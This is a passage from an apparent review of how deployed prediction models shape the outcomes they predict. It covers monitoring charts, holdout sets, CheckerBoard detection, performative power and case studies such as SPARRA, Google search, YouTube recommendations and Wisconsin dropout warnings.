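Applying each criterion to ordinary records and to records in which chance determines treatment gives six procedures. The criteria for average and subgroup accuracy need propensity weights. To estimate these from ordinary records, the hospital would first have to observe for a while how its clinicians assign treatment. The over-confidence criterion needs no weights, because it compares each outcome with the risk the model predicted for the treatment the patient received. However, it is harder to interpret and one-sided. All predicted risks at the hospital are below 50%, so it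 would respond only if actual risks rose above the predicted risks.

### Results when the true shift is known

Feng and colleagues then simulated a fixed model with one patient arriving at each time step. Patients' risks changed abruptly at step 500. The researchers set the control limits to allow false alarms in 10% of runs of 4,000 patients. The 12 scenarios varied which risk changed (with or without follow-up), the size of the change (10 or 20 percentage points), and who was affected (everyone, a group the monitor was already tracking, or a group defined incorrectly in the monitor).

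The chart that did not account for how clinicians assign treatment gave the fastest warning when risks changed for everyone, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. Its fast warnings were partly accidental, because observed positive predictive value (PPV) had already dropped when clinicians started using the model, and the shift at time 500 lowered it further.

Among the procedures that accounted for treatment, those that checked for over-confidence consistently detected shifts most often. Their advantage tended to be larger when the shift was small or affected fewer patients. The other procedures checked average or subgroup accuracy, and which of these did better depended on how many patients the shift affected and whether the monitored subgroup matched the affected patients.

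Randomizing treatment sped up detection when the risk with follow-up changed, but slowed it when the risk without follow-up changed. The ordinary records contained more evidence about the risk without follow-up because more patients went without it, and randomization moved some of those patients into the follow-up group. Randomization made little difference to the over-confidence criterion. It helped the other two criteria more because it made their weights less extreme. Feng and colleagues think that checking for over-confidence with ordinary records is a reasonable strategy in this case.

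The simulation gave the weighted charts an advantage because it treated the propensities as known almost exactly. A real hospital would need a long period of observation to estimate them that precisely.

### Why close adherence to the model is a problem

Weighted charts require positivity, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. The more accurate a model is, the more likely this condition is to fail, because clinicians have good reason to follow its recommendations. In the simulated ordinary records, if the model predicted that follow-up would lower a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, the patient had a 95% chance of receiving it. In the randomized records, where treatment assignment also favoured the recommended treatment, such a patient had a 73% chance.

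Weighting becomes unreliable well before the chance of going untreated reaches zero. If none of the hospital's 200 flagged patients received follow-up, one month's PPV would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With the follow-up rates in the table, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 12 points. If the nurses followed up 99% of the very frail patients instead of 90%, the standard error would be 39 points, because on average one untreated very frail patient a month would have to represent a hundred.

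Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid weights by monitoring only patients who receive standard care. They compare outcomes at each level of predicted risk, so it matters less that high-risk patients are missing. Having too few patients on standard care does not cause false alarms, but it can delay real ones.

The simulations included clinicians who ignore the model, clinicians who treat in proportion to predicted risk, and clinicians who treat nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk and hardly anyone below it. When risks changed most among high-risk patients, greater trust in the model substantially delayed detection, because these patients were the least likely to remain untreated. When risks changed equally among low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

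Retraining can also delay or prevent an alarm. After a large simulated shift, it delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. After a small one, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, because the model had often adapted before enough evidence accumulated. The absence of an alarm can therefore mean either that no shift occurred or that retraining adapted the model to it.

### What treatment-adjusted records reveal about feedback

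Once some frail patients go without follow-up, the hospital can use the weighted estimate to investigate why readmissions fell. The weighted count for flagged patients would be about 80 readmissions a month if follow-up caused the fall and 40 if the new drug did, the same counts the hospital would expect if it stopped flagging patients. One month of data is too little to distinguish the two explanations, because the count has a standard error of about 24 in the first case and 18 in the second. Averaging over six months would reduce these to about 10 and 7.

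This reasoning depends on conditional exchangeability, the assumption that among patients with the same recorded features, treatment is unrelated to how they would do without it. Suppose follow-up works, but the nurses skip very frail patients who seem to be doing well and do not record why. If the ten they skip have a 20% risk of returning instead of 60%, two of them return. The weighted count is then 2/0.1 + 10/0.5 = 40, the same as the drug would produce.

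Feng and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is sometimes enough. If untreated patients are healthier than others with the same predicted risk by an amount that stays constant over time, the bias cancels out when the analyst compares two periods. But at the hospital, nobody received follow-up before the model was deployed, so this selection began on the day of deployment, when the analyst needs it to stay constant. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, detection was worst when selection changed at the same time as the real shift.

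The records cannot show whether the nurses' unrecorded reasons matter. If a lottery decided who went without follow-up, those reasons could play no part.

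## Experiments that vary or withhold predictions

Under the 30% rule, the hospital's records cannot separate the effect of a flag from the effects of frailty and of everything else that changed when flagging began. Flagging frail patients by lottery would isolate the flag's effect, because the flagged and unflagged groups would otherwise differ only by chance, and an outside change such as the new drug would reach both alike. However, some people would receive a prediction their carers would not have chosen, or no prediction at all.

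### The hospital holds out 40 patients

Suppose the hospital randomly selects 40 of the month's 200 frail patients as a holdout set and doesn't flag them. The other 160 still get flags and follow-up, and about 32 of them (20%) should return. About 16 of the 40 held-out patients (40%) should return if follow-up caused the earlier fall in readmissions, but only about 8 (20%) if the drug caused it.

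In the follow-up world, the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of

√( 0.4 × 0.6 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 160 ) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 points. If exactly the expected numbers returned, the 95% interval would run from about 4 to 36 points. That excludes zero, but the numbers vary by chance, and a test at the 5% level would detect the difference in only about 70% of months. Pooling three months raises the chance of detection to about 99% and shrinks the margin of error from 16 points to 9.5.

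Holding out 100 patients would raise the chance of detection in a single month to nearly 90%, but it would also lead to 20 additional readmissions. Holding out 40 patients would lead to 8, and stopping all flags would lead to 40. In the drug world, none of these choices would harm anyone.

A holdout set also divides the total change in frail patients' risk into two parts:

flagged now − before = (held out now − before) + (flagged now − held out now)

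The first part is the exogenous change and the second is the feedback effect.

| Cause of the fall | Risk before | Held out now | Flagged now | Exogenous change | Feedback effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | −20 points |
| Drug | 40% | 20% | 20% | −20 points | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 30% | 20% | −10 points | −10 points |

The flagged patients' records are the same in all three rows, so only the held-out patients' records show the cause. With one month of records from each period, the estimates of the exogenous change and the feedback effect are about equally uncertain. In the first row, the standard error for the exogenous change is 8.5 points.

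### CheckerBoard detection

Gower-Winter and colleagues vary predictions by region instead of by lottery. Their method, CheckerBoard detection, looks for feedback that makes cases like those just predicted more or less frequent. For example, successful loan applicants may encourage similar people to apply. For a yes-or-no prediction, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of one feature into regions and assign the predictions 0 and 1 to them alternately, whatever the deployed model would predict.
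2. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, swap the predictions, so that regions with 0 now get 1 and the reverse. Repeat this after every trial.
3. In each trial, compare a window of the first cases with a window of the last. Among the cases assigned to a class, compute the share that really belong to it, and subtract the first window's share from the last window's. Make the same comparison for incorrect predictions.
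4. After the final trial, compare the changes for correct and incorrect predictions with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. A p-value below the chosen level counts as a detection.

The swaps help to separate feedback from outside change. A recession that brings more defaulters into one region does so regardless of the region's prediction at the time, whereas a feedback effect changes direction when the prediction changes.

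Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset with confirmed feedback of this kind, so they wrote a synthetic data generator. It draws cases from 200 clusters along a single feature, 100 for each class. Whenever a case receives the prediction that triggers feedback, its cluster's weight grows by σ, which makes similar cases more frequent. They ran each setting 50 times with 100,000 cases per run, normally using trials of 1,000 cases and windows of 100.

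Detection improved with stronger feedback and longer trials. In a version where feedback made similar cases rarer, the method detected the feedback in 4% of runs at σ = 0.0001, 50% at 0.001 and 100% at 0.01. Sudden outside changes seriously impaired detection only when they came more often than the swaps. Gradual changes had little effect in the experiments, but they can mislead the method if a cluster moves from one region to the next within a trial.

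The method falsely reported feedback in 0 to 20% of the runs that had none, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as a low rate, but the test's nominal level was 1%. At that level, about one false detection would be expected in 50 runs, even with a separate test for each class, while a 20% rate means ten. One likely reason is that the values for correct and incorrect predictions come from the same windows, while the Mann-Whitney test assumes that the two groups are independent. An operator should therefore first run the method on data without feedback to find out how often it gives false alarms.

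The researchers also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on records of water quality and loan applications for all but the weakest feedback. The method failed for both classes at every strength on credit-card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance, which leaves the method almost nothing to measure. About 99.8% of the transactions that the checkerboard assigns to the legitimate class are legitimate from the start, so that share can hardly rise. Almost none of those it assigns to the fraud class are fraudulent, and about 84% of windows of 100 transactions would contain no fraud.

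### Comparison with ADWIN and DDM

Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested two standard detectors, ADWIN and DDM, each paired with one of two simple classifiers. One classifier guessed at random, so it did not consistently reinforce any kind of case, and neither detector reliably found drift. The other predicted class 1 above a threshold and class 0 below it, which produced strong feedback. ADWIN then detected drift reliably at all but the lowest strength and did better than CheckerBoard detection. DDM never detected it, because the feedback made the classifier's predictions come true more often and so lowered its error rate.

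Like other standard detectors, ADWIN shows only that the data have changed, whereas CheckerBoard detection provides evidence about why.

That evidence is available only for a limited time, because the threshold classifier soon brings the stream to a state in which nearly all cases above the threshold belong to class 1 and nearly all below it to class 0. The mix of cases then stays constant, as it does at a performatively stable model, leaving no further drift to detect. The detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases and the checkerboard handled the rest, and to 4% when each handled half. With a checkerboard of smaller regions, which contradicted the classifier more often, the rate stayed at 100% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases but was only 12% when each handled half. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the checkerboard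 alone and handing over to the model gradually.

A holdout set still works after a system has settled, because it compares two groups in the same month instead of looking for a change within a trial. At the hospital with proportional effort, retraining has settled on a prediction of 26.7% for frail patients, but frail patients in the holdout set would have a risk of 40%.

CheckerBoard detection would miss the effect of the hospital's follow-up even in the first month, because flagged patients' risk stays at 20% throughout a trial and the first and last windows look alike. The method suits feedback that builds up over many cases. It also requires deliberate errors, which at the hospital would mean periods when nurses follow up the 800 other patients and none of the frail ones.

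### Random predictions before deployment

*Actions Have Consequences*, by two of the same researchers, describes a simpler test, which assigns each case a prediction by coin toss and compares the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test. An organization can run it while collecting training data and so learn, before deploying a model, whether predictions affect outcomes.

If a₀ and a₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions, the paper estimates the number of cases needed in each group as

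N = χ² · [ 2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)² ] / [ 2(a₀ − a₁)² ]

where χ² is the test's critical value, 3.84 at the 5% level. For frail patients with rates of 40% and 20%, N is about 40. At that size, however, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about 82 patients in each group.

For any budget, some effects are too small to detect. The paper calls the settings where this happens "regions of indistinguishability". Even by the paper's optimistic formula, telling a rate of 20% from one of 19% takes about 12,000 cases per group. If wrong predictions have serious consequences and the plausible effects fall in such a region, the paper suggests that deploying a model may be inappropriate unless some other method can detect those effects.

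Because the test compares overall outcome rates, opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose follow-up lowered the risk of readmission by 20 percentage points for frail patients but raised it by 5 points for everyone else. Among 200 frail patients and 800 others, it would prevent 40 readmissions and cause another 40, so the test would show no difference. A negative result therefore does not rule out feedback, though a positive result is still evidence of it.

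The paper also applies the test to real data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion store that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The "prediction" here is an item's position, and the outcome is whether the shopper clicks. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the test found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. Detection was harder because clicks were rare. After the researchers discarded enough non-clicks to balance the data, the test detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000, compared with 5% without balancing.

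### How large a holdout set should be

Holdout sets can also supply training data. Liley and colleagues suggested them as a remedy for naive updating, and Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues worked out the details in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2023). Shortly before each update, a random group of patients gets no risk score and receives ordinary care. The next model is trained only on this group, so it estimates patients' risk when no score has influenced their care. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because somebody chose not to treat them and they are therefore not a random sample.

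A larger holdout set exposes more people to care without a score, and a smaller one produces a less accurate model for everybody else. If n is the size of the holdout set and N counts both the held-out patients and those who will receive the new score, the total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out patients.

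Suppose the hospital retrains for a total of 2,400 frail patients, one year's worth, and assigns each readmission a loss of 1. Then k₁ is 0.4. If fewer than 30% of the held-out patients happen to be readmitted, the new model stops flagging frail patients, and the remaining patients' risk is 40% instead of 20%.

| Held-out patients | Their expected readmissions | Chance that the new model drops the flags | Total expected readmissions |
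|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 7% | 521 |
| 100 | 40 | 1.5% | 507 |
| 400 | 160 | almost zero | 560 |

The best size is close to 100. Naive updating would almost certainly remove the flags and lead to about 960 readmissions. Keeping the old model would lead to only 480, because in this example the risk without follow-up has not changed. Holding patients out to retrain a model is worthwhile only if outside changes are making the old one inaccurate.

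Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost falls up to an optimal size and rises beyond it under four assumptions:

- The cost for a patient without a score does not depend on how many such patients there are.
- More training data always make the score more useful.
- A score trained on enough data does better than ordinary care, and one trained on too little does worse.
- Each additional training record helps less than the one before.

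The hospital violates the third assumption because a model that drops every flag is no worse than having no model. A weaker theorem covers such cases and guarantees that some size between the extremes is best, though more than one size may be equally good.

The paper's main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one algorithm estimated the best holdout size at 10,271 women, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible algorithm estimated it at 13,313. The expected numbers of cases, 8,172 and 8,164, were almost the same because the curve of expected cases against holdout size is nearly flat around its minimum. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a holdout set that is too large over one that is too small, since results can worsen much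 faster below the best size than above it.

These figures are only illustrative. The researchers had no access to the original patient data and estimated the benefit of more training records from artificial data. Their published cost formula also exaggerates the benefit of aspirin, because it multiplies the risk of treated women by 0.37, the proportion of risk that aspirin removes, instead of 0.63, the proportion that remains.

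The researchers also compare strategies over many updates, measuring the harm in excess of what a perfect score would allow. Leaving out constants, a bound on the excess per unit of time is

N·δ + n/δ + N/n

where N is now the number of patients per unit of time and δ is the interval between updates. The terms represent drift between updates, harm to held-out patients and error from limited training data. If n grows like N^(1/3) and δ shrinks like N^(−1/3), all three terms grow like N^(2/3), so a population eight times as large has roughly four times the excess harm. If the operator never updates the model or updates it naively, the excess grows at least in proportion to the population. These results assume that risks change gradually, that squared prediction error falls in proportion to 1/n and that harm is proportional to squared error.

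### The ethics of withholding predictions

A held-out patient may be readmitted when a flag would have prevented it, while the benefit of holding that patient out goes to later patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the practice in terms of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and treating people justly. It also discusses informed consent and truthfulness towards patients.

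Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are often worse, because an outdated or naively updated score is wrong for the whole population, while a holdout set confines the harm to a limited group. Chislett and colleagues agree that every option is imperfect. Leaving a model alone, updating it without a holdout set and updating it with a holdout set all violate at least one ethical principle, so a violation alone cannot rule an option out. They conclude that the best choice depends on the setting, and that a holdout set may be the only viable way to update when nobody records how carers responded to scores.

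Whether a holdout set is acceptable depends mostly on the severity of the outcome. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider holdout sets easier to accept for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care often works well and errors are not life-threatening. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, k₁ is effectively infinite and no holdout set is permissible. Fybish and Susnjak also point to practical difficulties, giving readmission and mortality models as examples.

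Clinical equipoise, genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, can justify withholding follow-up from some of the hospital's patients in the first months, when nobody knows whether follow-up or the drug lowered readmissions. Once the results show that follow-up works, the hospital has to justify any further withholding by its value for building the next model. The objection to withholding follow-up would be much weaker if the nurses had time for only 160 of the 200 frail patients. Forty would then go without follow-up anyway, and a lottery would be a fair way to choose them.

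### Performative power

Experiments can also measure how strongly a system is able to influence people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

The sum runs over all people u in a population U. F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the models it could deploy. The data for person u are z(u) under the current action and would be z_f(u) if the firm took action f instead. The analyst chooses a distance suited to the question. "Sup" means the largest value that any action can produce, or the limit they approach.

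In this example, the outcome is readmission, coded as 0 or 1, and the hospital's only alternative is to flag nobody. In the follow-up world, flagging nobody would change at least 40 outcomes among 1,000 patients, so performative power is at least 0.04. In the drug world, performative power is zero. Unlike the shift measures, which compare different months, performative power compares the same people under two possible actions.

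Performative power depends on the set of actions and does not measure benefit. If follow-up also halved the risk of the other 800 patients, moving all the hospital's flags from the frail patients to the others would cause 40 readmissions and prevent 40. Performative power would then be at least 0.08, although the total number of readmissions would not change.

Performative power is defined by the largest effect that any of a firm's possible actions could have, so an experiment on a single action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues show that existing estimates of how an item's position affects clicks can provide such a bound. They also prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering people, so a model trained on current data is nearly as good for the firm as the performatively optimal one. In their theoretical market, a monopoly can have considerable performative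 power, but competition between two firms with equivalent services can reduce that power to zero.

### An experiment on online search

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured, without access to Google's algorithm, how far a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging a page. This question was important in the case that led the European Commission to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The study's participants installed Powermeter, a Chrome extension that briefly hid each results page, rearranged it at random and recorded the position of the element they clicked.

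The extension left some search pages unchanged. On others, it swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both. If a participant repeated a search or reloaded the page, the arrangement stayed the same. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analysed 45,625. They excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when participants might still have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably.

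On Google, moving the first result down one place lowered its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places lowered the rate by 27 percentage points. The table shows the loss as a share of the result's original clicks. The last four rows cover only searches for which Google displays a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
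| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added and moved down one place | 53% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added, and moved down one place | 66% |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these figures in a hypothetical calculation. If a price-comparison site got 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors came while it ranked first or second, small changes to the search results page could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

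In every arrangement, the result placed first received the most clicks on average. The researchers conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. A search company that judged its ranking by clicks alone would find support for any of them. Google's original top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first, so the original order did reflect relevance to some extent.

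The researchers contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not represent search users in general, although the Commission had reported a similar-sized effect for a two-place move in the United Kingdom. Only about 600 searches were on Bing, where the effect seemed larger but was much less certain. The experiment also covers only half of a feedback loop, because it shows that rankings change clicks but not how those clicks change later rankings.

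### Spillovers, delays and short trials

All these experiments can give biased results if one person's prediction affects another person's outcome. Suppose nurses learn from the flags which kinds of patients are at risk and start to follow up half of the held-out patients. The held-out patients' risk falls to 30%, and the measured effect is 10 percentage points instead of 20. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If the nurses spend the time they save by not following up held-out patients on the 160 flagged patients and lower their risk to 17%, the measured difference is 23 points, more than the hospital would achieve by flagging all 200.

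Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning carers instead of patients, so that either all of a carer's patients have scores or none do. This prevents some spillover but makes the results less precise, because patients with the same carers tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose the hospital's frail patients are in ten wards, with 20 in each, and the hospital withholds scores for two whole wards. If differences between wards account for 5% of the variance in outcomes, the standard error rises from 8.4 to about 11.7 points.

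In CheckerBoard detection, spillover occurs between neighbouring regions. A case near a boundary may encourage similar cases that fall on the other side, where they receive the opposite prediction and weaken the feedback loop. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made the clusters broader, smaller regions lowered the detection rate for all but the strongest feedback. They recommend making the regions as large as possible.

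In the search experiment, the researchers assumed that the arrangement of one page does not affect what a person does on later pages. To make this plausible, they chose small changes that test users did not notice. The Commission's experiment on Bing had to end after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality. But brief, unnoticeable changes may not show what a permanent one would do. If Google always put a worse result first, people might learn to look further down the page, which would make the long-term effect on clicks smaller than the experiment suggests.

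Delayed outcomes cause a different bias. *Actions Have Consequences* notes that an impatient analyst could test only the cases whose outcomes are already known. Ten days after discharge, the hospital knows which patients have been readmitted, but not which of the others will stay out for the full 30 days. Every patient with a known outcome has therefore been readmitted, in both groups, so the measured effect is zero whatever the true effect is. The hospital has to wait until 30 days have passed for every patient or use methods designed for incomplete follow-up.

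Short trials miss feedback that develops slowly. In the CheckerBoard experiments, weak feedback became visible only in long trials. But a longer trial also leaves more time for outside changes and exposes more people to wrong predictions. A one-month holdout set can measure how follow-up affects readmission within 30 days, but not whether patients gradually lose trust in the nurses' calls.

Even a long-running holdout set cannot detect every feedback effect. If a triage model changes which patients come to a hospital, the patients with and without predictions both come from the altered population, so comparing them gives no information about those who stayed away. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomize whole hospitals or switch the model on and off for long periods, which would leave them with a handful of hospitals or periods to compare instead of thousands of patients.

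## Evidence from systems in use

When a system covers everyone and has no holdout set, analysts need another way to estimate what would have happened without it. For comparison, they have used earlier periods, projected trends, automated users and people just on the other side of a threshold. How much of a change they can attribute to the system depends on how good the comparison is, and in some cases no comparison is available.

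### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland's health service has used a score called SPARRA since 2006 to predict who will need an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care. Public Health Scotland, the national agency, calculates the scores monthly for about 80% of residents. Version 3 ran from 2013 to 2023 without retraining. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from the 2013–2018 records of about 4.8 million people.

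Version 4 predicts better than version 3, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.78. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, version 4's group included about 4,000 more who later had an emergency admission or died. But GPs could see version 3's scores throughout the years covered by version 4's training data. If GPs responded to high scores with follow-up that prevented admissions, replacing version 3 would be a case of naive updating, and version 4 would underestimate the risk of the patients who had been helped. Version 3 had less of this problem because earlier versions had covered less than 30% of the population.

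Liley and colleagues could not measure how often this happened. Access to the score was so widespread that they could not observe Scottish medicine without it. Scotland also does not collect primary-care records centrally, apart from prescriptions, so the data contain little information about what GPs did after seeing a score. Version 4 uses version 3's score as an input, but this doesn't solve the problem because version 3 calculates its score from a patient's records by a fixed formula. Patients with the same records therefore always had the same score, which violates positivity.

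As a precaution, they instead proposed giving GPs whichever score is higher, version 3's or version 4's, although this makes ranking and calibration slightly worse. Ideally, GPs would act on version 3's score first and then on version 4's, as in successive adjuvancy, but that is impractical.

At the small hospital, the old model gives frail patients a risk of 40% and the retrained one gives them 20%. The rule uses the higher score, so these patients stay flagged and readmissions stay at 120 a month. If the new drug caused the fall, the patients still stay flagged, and nurses keep following up 200 people who no longer need it. The rule protects patients if the retrained model underestimates their risk, but it can't be used to tell whether the model does. It also preserves any overestimates in version 3, including those that arose because treatment has improved since 2012.

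*Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated page by the Vallejos Group, the research group of one of the project's leaders, describes version 4 as soon to replace version 3 but does not mention the higher-of-two rule. If version 4 replaces version 3 outright, the risk that Liley and colleagues warned about remains. Public Health Scotland could also obtain the missing comparison by introducing version 4 in randomly chosen practices first, because similar patients would then get different scores in the same month depending on their practice.

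### Why stable accuracy does not settle the matter

Public Health Scotland intends to run version 4 for years without retraining, so Liley and colleagues tested whether a fixed model would stay accurate. They trained a model on data available on 1 May 2014 and used it to predict admissions from five later dates, the last in May 2017. Its AUC did not fall significantly at any of these dates.

This is good evidence that the model can be left unchanged for a few years, but it is not evidence against feedback. GPs never saw the test model's predictions, so those predictions could not have affected anyone. Version 3 could have, but it was in use with the same coefficients when the training data were collected and at all five test dates. If it prevented a similar share of admissions every year, a model trained and tested in those years would show no change.

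At the hospital, a model trained in the first month of follow-up would also stay perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.58, while follow-up continued to prevent readmissions.

AUC can also miss an effect that begins during the test, because it measures only how well a model ranks people. If follow-up halved the risk of every patient at the hospital, readmissions would fall from 160 to 80, but the AUC would fall only from 0.68 to 0.66. Checking calibration, as Liley and colleagues also did, would reveal the change but not its cause.

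### What hospitals have measured and what they infer

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts readmission within 30 days, and the hospital uses it to judge the quality of care. They tracked the ratio of observed to expected readmissions from January 2018 to March 2022. It showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then may have started to fall. They note that a falling ratio could mean the hospital was preventing more readmissions or the model had become miscalibrated. Some patients may also have been readmitted to other hospitals, which Vanderbilt's records would not show.

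The second model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. During its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who had the outcome. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136. This time Davis and colleagues could identify the cause. The hospital had just extended the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the kinds of patients it had covered from the beginning, the number was 22. That figure approximates what the hospital would have seen without the extension, and it shows that the model's performance had hardly changed for those patients. To explain the jump, Davis and colleagues needed a record of where and when the hospital used the model, which no drift detector would have supplied.

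Running a model silently, without showing anyone its predictions, can rule out feedback. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial of a model that predicts a kidney obstruction in infants. The model's performance deteriorated because the new patients differed in age and in the proportion of left and right kidneys, and because the data had a different format. The predictions could not have caused the decline, since no clinician saw them. A silent trial can also provide a reference window from immediately before deployment, although the effect of showing the predictions would still be confounded with anything else that changes on the same day.

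The 2025 review of feedback in intensive-care models by Balcarcel and colleagues contains no measurements of feedback. Its two examples, the patients denied ECMO and the sepsis patients whose blood pressure never falls, are hypothetical, and the ECMO example includes a retraining phase that runs to 2030. Each step is plausible, because clinicians act on predictions, treatment changes outcomes, and retraining uses those outcomes. But Balcarcel and colleagues infer the loop from these steps and do not establish how often such loops occur in intensive care or how large they are.

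Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely and the model seems to be getting worse, the decline may be a sign of success. This record helps because a model that everyone ignores cannot have an effect through treatment. But close adherence does not establish an effect, because the small hospital's nurses follow up every flagged patient in the drug world too. For stronger evidence, the review recommends trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use a model or not, but warns that these can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

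### New vocabulary in scientific abstracts

After chatbots spread following ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers had no comparable group of scientists without access to them. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) therefore projected what scientists would have written without them. They counted the words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024, extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, and compared the projection with the word's actual frequency. The method resembles the calculation of excess deaths in a pandemic.

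Words such as "delves" and "underscores" appeared many times more often than projected. Kobak and colleagues estimated from this excess that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The figure is meant as a lower bound, because a language model can revise an abstract without adding any marker words.

A projected trend is normally a weak stand-in, because the difference from it includes the effect of every outside change, such as the small hospital's new drug. The vocabulary study is more convincing because the change it found is so specific. The COVID-19 pandemic also changed scientific vocabulary abruptly, but the new words were mostly about subject matter. The new words in 2024 were mostly stylistic, and chatbots were known to use them unusually often. It is hard to think of another event that would lead thousands of unrelated laboratories to adopt words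 like "delve" in the same two years.

The estimate of 13.5% is less certain than the finding that chatbots had an influence. If scientists pick up the new words from reading each other's abstracts, some of the excess comes from people who never used a chatbot, and the figure may no longer be a lower bound. Authors who delete "delves" because it has become notorious lower the estimate. The study shows that language models changed the text that people publish, which is the first half of a feedback loop, but not what happens to later models that train on that text.

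### Recommendations and viewers' own preferences

A person who watches many partisan videos on YouTube may have been led to them by the recommender or may have sought them out. Viewing records mix these two influences because the recommender responds to what the person has already chosen. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) separated the two influences with automated accounts (bots). Some bots repeated the viewing sequences of real users. Others copied a real user's viewing up to a certain point, then chose from YouTube's recommendations by a simple rule.

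The two kinds of bot started with the same history, so YouTube had the same information about both. One then kept following a real user's choices, while the other followed only recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the users they had copied, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content. In another experiment, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. Sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, but home page recommendations adapted more slowly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

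The experiment removes the user's choices but leaves the recommender in place, so it does not measure what people would watch on YouTube without recommendations. To find that out, researchers would have to withhold recommendations from people.

The study may also attribute some of the recommender's influence to users. The copied histories came from people who already used YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have helped form their preferences. Bots also cannot be persuaded by a video, so if a recommended video persuades someone who later searches for more like it, the comparison with bots would treat that search as the user's own preference. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what the recommender offers people with a given history than of how it changes them over months or years.

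### Wisconsin's early-warning labels

The Dropout Early Warning System gave each middle-school student in Wisconsin's public schools a score (the predicted probability of finishing high school on time) and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to help students labeled high risk first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined about 215,000 students whose scores and graduation outcomes were both known.

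Students graduated more often than their scores implied. For example, about 80% of White students with a score of around 35% graduated on time. This gap could have arisen because the warnings worked and helped students avoid the predicted outcome, or because the model underestimated their chances of graduating from the start. The AUC was 0.80, down from 0.86 in an early evaluation, and this decline is equally ambiguous.

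To separate these explanations, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. The system calculated a margin of error for each score, nearly always about 3 percentage points, and compared the resulting range with a threshold of 78.5%:

- If the whole range was below the threshold, the student was labelled high risk.
- If the range included the threshold, the label was moderate risk.
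- If the whole range was above it, the label was low risk.

A student with a score of 75.4% would thus normally be labelled high risk, and one with 75.6% moderate risk. Such students should be almost identical except for their labels. Those on the moderate side stand in for a world in which the students on the other side had not been labelled high risk. With u for the upper end of a student's range, the researchers fitted

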